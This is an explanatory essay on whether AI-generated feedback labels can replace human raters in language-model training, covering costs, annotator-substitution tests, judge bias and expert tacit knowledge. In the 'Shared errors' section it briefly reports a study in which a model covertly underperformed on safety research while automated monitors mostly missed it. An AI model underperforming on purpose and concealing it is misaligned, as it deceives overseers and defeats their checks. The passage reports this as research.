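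SkyRL-SQL is a small model that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The compute to train it cost $360, while Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 training examples cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model trained on about 140,000 examples, they put the data at $14 million and the compute at $500,000, a ratio of 28.

Both data costs assume a price of $100 per example, and nobody is known to have paid either amount. NovaSky, the team behind SkyRL-SQL, reports using about 600 examples but doesn't report what they cost. For MiniMax-M1, Zhu and Kang estimate what the examples would have cost if they had been labeled by people rather than taken from another model. They note that even at a tenth of the assumed price, data would still cost more than compute in both cases.

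A larger error in the assumed price per example could change the conclusion for MiniMax-M1. Its data and compute costs are equal at $3.57 per example, which is within the range that Lambert gives for human preference labels. The conclusion is fairly safe for the smaller model, SkyRL-SQL, because its costs are equal at $0.60 per example, which is below that range. A checkable task also usually takes more work than a preference label, and at Barber and Denain's lowest price of $200, SkyRL-SQL's 600 examples would cost $120,000.

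A bigger problem with the industry-wide ratio is that it counts only the final training run of each model as compute. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that this leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centers. A laboratory runs many experiments before a final run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, estimates that OpenAI alone used about $5 billion of compute for research and training in 2024. Scale AI's entire revenue that year was about $870 million. The ratio also counts vendors' revenue from customers who trained none of the models on the list.

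ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and reinforcement learning environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for the company's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That would make human data and environments about a tenth of the compute bill in 2025. The Decoder relays a later forecast that OpenAI will spend $32 billion on model training in 2026, so the proportion may since have fallen.

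Zhu and Kang's ratio can still be useful in the narrower case of a developer that already knows how to train a model and needs only the data and one final run. Across a leading laboratory's whole budget, compute costs much more than data. If OpenAI had halved its planned spending on experts and environments in 2025, it would have saved about 5% of what it spent on these and research compute together. For a small team with a $360 training run, however, human labels could easily be most of the budget. The financial case for replacing people is therefore weakest at the companies that train the most widely used models.

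### Price and value

Before anyone rates its answers, a model learns from text that developers have mostly taken from the internet without paying. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Under these assumptions, a 70,000-word novel would cost about $150 to write.

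Even so, the writing would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The ratio is about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which is well above that range. The assumptions are deliberately low. Under them, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

This estimate concerns writers, most of whom never agreed to work for an AI developer. Raters accept a job and get paid for it, so the estimate can't show that they earn too little. It does show that a buyer can pay far less for something than it is worth to them. Developers paid almost nothing for the text because they could copy it, even though the models would not exist without it.

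The cost of rewriting the text doesn't measure its value either. Kandpal and Raffel's method assigns a page of spam the same cost as a page of a physics textbook. Three of the ten companies they examined would have owed more than their annual revenue, and a company facing such a bill would have bought much less text. The text's value to developers must lie somewhere between nothing and the cost of replacing it.

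The same gap can exist for a human label. Its price depends on what people will accept for the work, while its value to the developer depends on how much worse the model would be without it. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* gives an example from text-to-SQL, the task SkyRL-SQL was built for. Reviewers found errors in 52.8% of a standard test set of questions and database queries. The company then trained an open model on verified examples, and the model scored 88.55% on a corrected test, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Its researchers concluded that mistakes in the usual training data had been limiting models' performance. A developer who skipped the checking would have saved money but got a worse model, and might never have noticed if it used only the uncorrected test.

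虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data market, found prices of ¥1,000 to ¥3,000 (about $150 to $440) for one record of how someone used an AI application, and about ¥10,000 for a complete record of a work task. At those prices, some laboratories have begun to measure what they get for their money. They train with and without a batch of data to see what it contributed, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

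This calculation still treats feedback as a cost, and it is reliable only if the tests behind it are. 虎嗅 also reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them. A laboratory that had valued its data by scores on that test could have dropped good suppliers and kept bad ones.

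## When a model's label can replace a person's

If a model's label costs a tenth or a hundredth as much as a person's, a developer needs a reason to keep paying people. The argument for replacing them runs as follows:

1. A label is worth only the information it carries.
2. A model's label carries at least as much information as a rater's.
3. A model's label costs less.
4. So the developer should replace the rater with a model.

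At current prices, the third premise is true of almost any label a model can produce. The first is disputed, because some critics think people's judgments have an authority that doesn't depend on how informative they are. The second is a factual claim, but testing it requires first specifying what the label should be informative about, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two answers one person prefers, or what share of a group would find a comment offensive. The number of human labels matters too, because a model's label can be as informative as one rater's but much less informative than the labels of a hundred raters.

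### Same pairs, different labelers

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known early test. They had PaLM 2 relabel pairs of answers that people had already labeled, trained one reward model on each set of labels, and used each reward model to train a small language model. Human evaluators compared the resulting models with the starting model, which had learned only from instructions and examples.

| Human evaluators' verdict | AI feedback | Human feedback |
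|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are too small to be statistically significant. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. On harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64%, AI feedback did clearly better.

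The judge didn't have to be larger than the model it was training. When the two were the same size, evaluators still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. AI labels also had the advantage of showing how close a judgment was, because PaLM 2 gave each answer a probability, such as 60% and 40%, while the human labels in these datasets recorded only which answer was preferred.

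These results support the second premise for summaries of Reddit posts and for ordinary chat, with 2023 models. Lambert reports that early studies, mainly of chat, found that AI feedback could completely replace human feedback. In the later work Lambert describes, which tested models more broadly and included some reasoning tasks, the best results came from sending a set of difficult items to people and the rest to a model.

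### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise is random error, so it averages out over many labels, but bias is error in a consistent direction, so buying more labels doesn't remove it.

Suppose raters can always tell which of two answers is better but make a random mistake one time in five. The better answer then wins 80% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. The mistakes make the gap smaller than it should be, but it still favors the better answer, and more labels will make the estimate more precise.

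Suppose a model judge always picks the longer answer. It will misrank every pair in which the worse answer is longer. A million more of its labels would only reinforce this mistake in the reward model, and the language model would learn to be wordy. Lambert warns of "tricky, unintended second-order effects" of this kind. He says human data is harder to collect and filter but gives a very reliable signal once a developer has done that work.

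The second premise can therefore be true of one label but false of 100,000 taken together. A judge that is more accurate than a typical rater on a single pair may be much less accurate than a large crowd, because the crowd's mistakes cancel out, unlike the judge's.

The rule has exceptions. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers in Anthropic's early work shared a bias, and hiring more of them would not have removed it. Models are also less biased than people on some tasks.

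### Estimating what a group thinks

The case for models is strongest for one of those tasks, predicting how a group of people would judge something on average. A standard reward model has a similar target, since it merges many raters' choices into a single score. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, point out that a person asked what a group thinks doesn't know the answer either. Both the person and the model are estimating a number, so researchers can compare their accuracy.

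Their main dataset contains 120 online comments. About 55 women and 54 men in the United States had said whether they themselves found each comment toxic, and the researchers collected about 15 such labels per comment from non-binary people. The share of each group that called a comment toxic served as the true answer. Other people and language models from four families then estimated that share without access to the direct labels.

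For all three groups, a single guess from a GPT model was more accurate than a single guess from a person. People tended to guess too low, and they did even worse when estimating the views of a group they didn't belong to, especially when women estimated men's views. More surprisingly, one model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of direct labels from three to five women, who each reported only her own opinion.

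The explanation lies in a formula for the error of an average of $k$ estimates:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Error here means the average squared distance from the truth. $V$ is the variance of a single estimate, or how much it scatters. The correlation $\gamma$ measures how much the estimates share the same random error, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always err together. The last two terms are the variance of the average. The variance of the sum of $k$ estimates consists of $k$ variances of $V$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\gamma V$, and dividing by $k^2$ gives those two terms. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows.

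Suppose 40% of a group finds a comment toxic. A randomly chosen member answers yes (1) or no (0), and such answers average 0.4, so they have no bias. Their variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. If the raters are independent, $\gamma$ is zero and their error is $0.24/k$. A model with a bias of 0.2, which would typically put the share at 60% instead of 40%, and a variance of 0.01 has an error of

$$0.2^2 + 0.01 = 0.05$$

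One rater has an error of 0.24, nearly five times the model's, even though the rater is a member of the group and the model is off by 20 percentage points. Four raters together have an error of 0.06, and five have an error of 0.048, slightly less than the model's.

If a human label costs ten times as much as a model's, those five raters cost fifty times as much for an error that is 4% smaller. Few developers would pay that. But asking the model repeatedly can't reduce its error below 0.04, because the bias remains. Seven raters have a smaller error than that, and fifty reduce it to about 0.005.

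The model's advantage also depends on how divided the group is. If 95% of members find a comment toxic, the variance of one member's answer is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, so a single rater is more accurate than a model whose error is 0.05. Models are therefore most useful when people disagree about a question and the developer can afford only a few raters.

### Where the estimates get worse

Amin and colleagues describe several limits and tested some of them on DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The error of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose when the target narrowed from all college-educated people to smaller groups of them. Its error was also generally higher for racial groups that make up a smaller share of the population. But many models estimated the views of Gen Z men with no more than a high school education at least as well as those of Gen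 Z overall, perhaps because such men are well represented in the training data.

A model can also predict each group's average fairly well and still miss the differences between groups. Human guessers did better than most of the models at predicting which comments non-binary people and men would see differently. The evidence on non-binary people is weaker, because the true answer for each comment came from only about 15 direct labels. With opinion split 40 to 60, an average of 15 labels has an expected squared error of about 0.016 from sampling alone.

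Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made it worse at estimating what people would say. Amin and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that the models had shifted from predicting people's answers to applying the written definition of toxicity. That may be appropriate when a developer wants a rule applied, but it biases the results when the developer wants to know what people think.

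The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average bias in estimating women's views rose from 0.009 to 0.098, while variance fell sharply. Other models showed the same general pattern. So post-training made these models less noisy and more biased, which is closer to how Lambert describes AI data.

A biased model that gives nearly the same number each time looks precise, so its bias is hard to notice from its answers alone. Amin and colleagues could measure the bias because dozens of people had labeled each comment. They recommend checking models against people in each subgroup, and repeating the check periodically even where models do most of the labeling. They also warn against extending their results to political, moral or aesthetic questions without new tests. Their models estimated a percentage for a comment, which is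 a different task from choosing between two answers to a prompt.

### Giving the model a seat on the panel

Most developers don't have 50 labels per item. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide whether a model may replace annotators on a particular task with far fewer. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one of them aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or the absent person agrees more with those who remain. A tie counts for both. This gives two proportions, the share of items on which the model did at least as well, $\rho_{\text{model}}$, and the share on which the person did, $\rho_{\text{person}}$. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

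$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The researcher repeats this for each annotator and corrects for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ favors the model, on the grounds that human annotation is more expensive and takes more effort. Suppose that, out of 100 items, an expert agrees with the other experts more than the model does on 25, the model agrees with them more on 20, and the two tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the proportions are 0.80 for the expert and 0.75 for the model. The expert is the better annotator on this sample, but the model wins the comparison with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the value that Calderon and colleagues recommend for experts. If the results for the other two experts look the same, the model passes the test. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, it fails.

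A pass therefore shows that the model's labels are good enough given their price. It doesn't establish the second premise of the replacement argument, because the test also relies on the third. This is a sensible way to decide what to buy, provided that readers of the result know the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They suggest the largest allowance for experts because expert labels are the most expensive and the most reliable, but experts also tend to work where mistakes are serious. They accept any value that its user can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider.

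The choice of allowance often decides whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues plotted the results of four models across a range of allowances. All four failed on every dataset but one when the allowance was below 0.05, and they passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3.

With the recommended values, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, sometimes only after the researchers added examples to its prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with language models. Of the ten tasks, this is the most similar to preference labeling for RLHF. The models were from 2024, however, and included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

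In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. Their version of the test also works when different people label different items, as is usual in crowdsourcing. It measures how much panels of three people agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the model's and measures agreement again. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. For example, if agreement among the three people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44.

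Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every kind of data, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. Models passed in 71 of them, or 35%. With the prompting method that suited each model best, the number rose to 95, or 47%. With those methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed the test on a dataset of restaurant reviews. None passed it on a dataset called Loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90 and fell to 0.61 when even the best model replaced a person. As of November 2026, the second premise is true for some tasks and false for others, so a developer has to test each task. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

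Models that pass are often better than another human annotator would be. In 49 of the 71 passing cases, the panel that included a model agreed more than the all-human panel. One image dataset also had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the accurate models were the ones that passed. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

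### What a pass leaves open

Both tests rely on people agreeing with each other, and people often disagree about preferences. Omar and colleagues measured human agreement below 0.2 on most of the datasets in which people compared generated content. For synthetic speech it was 0.01. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. A pass then shows only that one uninformative label can replace another. Low agreement could come from the raters, the way the job is set up, or real differences in taste, and the test doesn't distinguish these. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, meets that standard at 0.28, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel raised agreement to 0.33.

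Higher average agreement across all raters can also hide a model's failure within one demographic group. On DICES-350, four models passed when the panels came from all raters together. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

Each panel also kept two human labels on every item, so the fact that a model can replace one person out of three doesn't show that three copies of it can replace all three. Under Amin and colleagues' formula, the first model adds an estimate whose errors differ from those of the two people, while a second copy mostly repeats the first one's errors.

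Chehbouni and colleagues raise a broader objection in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (August 2025), drawing on measurement theory, the study of what makes a measurement trustworthy in the social sciences. They question four common assumptions about model judges: that they can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they save money. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that always picks the longer answer is reliable but not a valid measure of quality. Agreement with people is some evidence of validity, but weak evidence if those people were unsuited to the task. In expert fields, skilled raters may also notice things that a crowdworker would miss and the judge's instructions leave out.

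### When the model is better than its judge

Developers also want to use judges to test their newest models, which may be better than any judge available. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many human labels a judge can save in that situation.

Treating the judge's answers as correct can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets them right and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Scored against the judge's answers, A gets 95, because it loses a point for each of the 5 questions that it got right and the judge got wrong. B loses 15 points the same way and gets 85, so the better model ranks lower.

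Statisticians can correct for a judge's bias. They collect correct labels for a small random sample, measure how far the judge's scores differ from the true ones there, and adjust its average on a much larger sample. Dorner and colleagues show that in their setting no unbiased method can multiply the value of the correct labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then prove that $r^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers are. The factor is therefore at most 2. If a developer would need 1,000 human labels without a judge, it needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge's own labels are free and unlimited.

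An example shows why the savings are so small. Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades those answers correctly 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Then $r^2$ is about 0.44, and the developer needs about 560 human labels instead of 1,000. If the judge instead misses 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones, $r^2$ is about 0.20, and the developer still needs about 800. Both judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate is a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save.

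In experiments with GPT-4 and other models of the time, the savings usually stayed below a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it tested. They were larger than that mainly when a strong judge scored a much weaker model.

The proof assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, or if the developer can train a specialized judge, the savings can be larger. In general, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model can save up to a factor of four. The result also applies to human crowdworkers, whose labels are of little use for checking a model more accurate than they are.

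Dorner and colleagues' theorem is about testing, so it doesn't limit how many training labels a model can supply. But even a laboratory that trains entirely on AI labels has to test its newest model, and where a program can't check the answers, it still needs people to supply at least half as many trusted labels as it would need without AI labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper, reports that most evaluation pipelines skip the correction and either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the question in several ways. Its method includes the judge's rates of false approval and false rejection in the estimate.

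### Shared errors

A judge model is poor at catching mistakes it would make itself. If the judge and the model in training have both learned the same false claim about a drug, the judge will score the false answer highly, and training will make that answer more common. Lambert notes that language models rate their own answers above those of other models. According to research that Dorner and colleagues review, they also give higher scores to longer answers and answers with lists, whatever their quality.

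Neither version of the annotator test would catch a mistake that the model shares with the human annotators, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. But people and models don't share all their mistakes, which is one reason to keep some people in the process even when the model annotates better on average.

Adding more models is a weaker remedy. When Amin and colleagues averaged the estimates of models from different families, the error fell modestly and was often still higher than the best single model's. Models trained on much the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

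A judge could also do worse work than it is capable of. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's automated monitors mostly missed it. This is a reason to have a check from outside the model.

### Dividing the labels

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer might do best by using both. Lee and colleagues tried combining human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. Later schemes give some items to people and others to models.

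In RLTHF, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model first labels every pair. A reward model trained on those labels then helps find the pairs that the first model probably got wrong, and people correct them. The researchers reported that after several rounds, this method matched full human labeling with 6 to 7% of the human effort.

Schemes of this kind replace more than nine in ten human labels, but they also show that some labels are worth more than others. A person's label adds almost nothing to an easy pair that a model also gets right, and a great deal to a pair that the model gets wrong. The schemes come close to vindicating the replacement argument, but its second premise holds only for the easy pairs.

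Finding the hard pairs is the difficult part. The judge's inconsistent mistakes stand out because they don't fit the pattern of its other labels, but a consistent bias is part of that pattern. If the judge always prefers longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels learns to prefer them too, and none of those pairs looks suspicious. To catch such a bias, a developer also has to have people label some randomly chosen pairs, including many that the judge seems to have labeled well.

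## What skilled raters know and cannot fully write down

A developer who sends hard comparisons to human raters needs raters who can judge them. A dietitian comparing two meal plans for someone with diabetes may see at once that one won't work, and only later be able to explain why. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognizing a face. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a thousand, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

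In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because they want to keep a secret or don't realize what a newcomer needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it and keep it current by taking part. Cycling in traffic requires some of this collective knowledge, because what drivers expect of a cyclist varies by city.

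Judging text takes little bodily skill, so the relational and collective kinds of tacit knowledge matter most for raters. A dietitian may follow an unspoken rule that she could state if asked. Her sense of what her colleagues would now consider bad advice is harder to state, and it changes as the profession does.

Tacit knowledge differs from a credential. A license shows that someone passed examinations, which mostly test what candidates can state, and an unlicensed home aide may be the first to notice that a client is getting worse. Tacit knowledge also differs from personal taste. Someone who prefers milk chocolate to dark can't be mistaken about it, but a psychologist who expects a reply to frighten a patient can be wrong, and the patient's reaction may show it. AI companies also use "taste" to mean expertise. When Anthropic called its Opus 4.7 model more "tasteful", a spokesperson said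 in Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) that its work was closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work."

### The argument from tacit knowledge

The case against automating skilled ratings runs as follows:

- In skilled fields, good ratings draw on knowledge that raters have not put into words, and perhaps can't.
- Instructions, constitutions and rubrics contain only what someone has put into words.
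- So a model judge that works from these documents lacks some of what made the ratings good.

The conclusion follows only if the judge knows nothing beyond the documents. But a language model has also learned from a great deal of other text, some of it written by dietitians and psychologists. The argument therefore depends on how much the written criteria leave out and how much of that the model already knows.

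### A curator and a checklist

The museum rubric that Lambert reproduces shows how much a written list can cover. A judge can count the artifacts, check that they come from different cultures and periods, and look for a description of each one's significance and unexplained origins. These checks would catch many weak answers, and a model can make them in seconds.

Suppose an answer includes the Antikythera mechanism, the Phaistos Disc and a crystal skull, all described in lively, well-organized prose. The curator asked for obscure artifacts, but the Antikythera mechanism is one of the most famous objects from the ancient world. None of the ten criteria mentions obscurity. A curator would also doubt that the Greek museums that own the mechanism and the disc would lend them. Laboratory tests have shown that several crystal skulls in major museums are modern. One criterion requires information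 to be communicated "accurately", which could count against the skull, but only if the judge already knows about the tests.

Once someone pointed out the gap, a curator could fill it by writing down criteria for obscurity, authenticity and the chance of a loan. This part of the curator's knowledge is therefore only relational.

Other criteria are harder to improve, such as the requirements that the answer convey "a sense of intrigue" and that each artifact contribute something unique to the theme. Whoever applies these criteria still has to decide what is intriguing, and a curator who has watched visitors walk past a display case has better grounds for deciding than most people. Adding criteria to define intrigue would add more words that need interpreting.

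### Experts against model judges

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with ten registered dietitians, who had 9.6 years of experience on average, and ten clinical psychologists, who had 15.2. For each field, the researchers wrote 25 requests for advice, on topics such as food allergies or depression, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered them. The experts and GPT-4 each chose the better answer to each request and explained why.

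GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues then recruited ten lay people per field, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time. The researchers suspect that models learn lay preferences because lay people supply most of the training labels.

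The sample was small. All of GPT-4's agreement rates on overall preference are multiples of 4%, which is what the researchers would get from a single group verdict on each of 25 requests. If they counted this way, the difference between 64% and 80% is four requests.

The experts' reasons are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, which can leave patients with a fixed and mistaken idea of themselves. Another preferred a short answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find a long one worrying. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, and it often failed to flag advice that the experts considered dangerous. The study shows that the experts noticed things GPT-4 missed, but they wrote their reasons down in a sentence or two, and most of what they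 noticed would fit in a rubric.

Later studies used newer models and more kinds of work. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, had people from the relevant occupation compare finished pieces of work. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. Its developers also trained a model to make the same comparisons. *MKA* (2026) also covers professional tasks, but its raters check each piece of work against criteria such as a computed value and an allowed margin of error. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers and models judged which of two research proposals was better.

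| Work judged | Model judge's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary advice | 64% | 75% | Szymanski and colleagues |
| Mental health advice | 60% | 72% | Szymanski and colleagues |
| Finished professional work | 66% | 71% | *GDPval* |
| Professional work, criterion by criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% | *MKA* |
| AI safety research proposals | 60% | 77% | Baig and colleagues |

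The gap is smallest where someone has already turned the expertise into factual checks, and largest for research proposals, which have no checkable answer. The argument from tacit knowledge predicts roughly this pattern. The research result is uncertain, though, because it rests on 92 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model. Baig and colleagues also deliberately kept pairs on which researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores, and people agree more easily on such pairs.

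Medical experts also disagree about written criteria. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians decide whether an answer meets a criterion that another physician wrote. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), they disagree in about 22.5% of cases, which limits how well any grader can match them. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on a measure of agreement with physicians, where 1 is perfect, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the subject. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), newer graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on a sample of the English cases, where physicians scored 0.728 against each other. Two physicians who graded Japanese versions for the same project gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items.

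These disagreements show that a written criterion still leaves room for judgment, which supports the argument from tacit knowledge. But if two experienced physicians apply the same criterion to the same answer and reach opposite verdicts, their experience alone doesn't show which of them is right. None of these studies followed patients or clients to find out, so a judge that agrees with experts less often than they agree with each other could still be right more often than they are.

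### Who writes the criteria

A developer could let a model apply a rubric but have people write it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes the rubric. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, such as pairs in which the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Model judges then chose the better answer in each pair without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human-written one.

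Gemini 3 Pro's choice of answer matched people's preference 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 60.4% with its own rubric, and 82.5% with the human rubric. All seven judges in this comparison did 22 to 28 percentage points better with the human rubric than with their own. Using more computation to write as many as 32 rubrics barely changed a judge's accuracy, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria.

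In one prompt, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years, but gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The annotators recognized that this was unrealistic and rewarded an answer that said so. The model's rubric listed programming tools that the user had never mentioned.

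The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose pairs that mislead judges. The preferences and the rubrics also both came from people, so they may share some conventions. The annotators' advantage was knowing which of the many possible criteria mattered for a given request, and they could put that knowledge into words by writing the criteria.

The same advantage appears in professional fields. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics for medical questions missed criteria based on clinical practice, and that the model's rubrics came closest to human ones when it was shown human rubrics for similar questions. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) trained one version of a model on human-written rubrics and another on rubrics by o3-mini. On a test graded with expert rubrics, the version trained on human rubrics scored 39.2 and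 the other 37.1, a modest difference on a test that favors human criteria. *SoK* (2026), a survey of grading methods, reviews comparisons in law in which generated rubrics fell short of expert ones. But the models in those comparisons had no reference solution, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that such solutions consistently improve generated rubrics. *SoK* also warns that persuasiveness and the weighing of arguments may be hard to capture with any criteria fixed in advance.

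The best evidence on the other side comes from finance. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote general guidance once instead of a rubric for every question. GPT-5.6 Sol then researched the correct values and drafted each rubric, and Claude Opus 5 checked the sources and calculations. Three analysts compared these rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. Each analyst preferred the generated rubrics by a statistically significant margin.

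The analysts worked for the company that built the system, although the blind comparison reduces the risk of favoritism. They also found gaps in the generated rubrics, such as missing steps and overly generous margins of error. Lee, Yun and colleagues didn't test the rubrics in training, but their result shows that experts don't have to write every rubric. In this system, experts contribute principles that apply to many questions and screen a bank of 200 tasks for which models wrote the criteria.

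Experts can also be poor at writing down what they know. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two tests. In 10 of them, the requirements that an expert panel judged less essential carried more of the score. The panel could recognize what was essential, but the rubric writers had not turned that knowledge into sensible weights. This supports the claim that some expertise is hard to state, and it is a reason not to treat an expert's rubric as the truth. A developer might get more from asking experts to correct a model's draft.

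### More than a choice between A and B

Raters can also tell designers that the instructions are wrong. In its early RLHF projects, on summaries in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI ran a shared chat room where researchers answered raters' questions. The InstructGPT team changed its labeling instructions during the project as it better understood what it was trying to measure, and rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages.

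Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that contains a false claim. One answer repeats the claim, the other corrects it, and the instructions don't say which to prefer. If 2% of 100,000 prompts are like this, a rater who asks about it on the first day can settle how to label 2,000 of them. A rater who can only click A or B has to guess, and the data won't show which labels were guesses.

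A developer can ask a model judge to report such cases too. *FinAutoRubric* records conflicts between a question and its criteria, and passes a rubric to a person when the automatic checks fail. But a judge can report only the problems it detects, and the judges in *RubricBench* often did not detect that a request was impossible or incomplete.

Conversation also improves the labels. Baig and colleagues had four researchers judge each set of proposals separately, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards among judgments in which the researchers felt strong confidence. Sometimes one researcher had misread a proposal. At other times they disagreed about whether a technique would work, and a vote would have recorded that disagreement but not the reason for it.

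Many projects give experts no such opportunity. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources, where people such as farmers and radiologists supplied the data. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standardized, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed workers for being lazy, corrupt or disobedient, and disciplined them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that this wastes expertise, and that the experts should help create the datasets and models. Because the interviews were with developers, they are better evidence of how developers saw the experts than of what the experts could have added.

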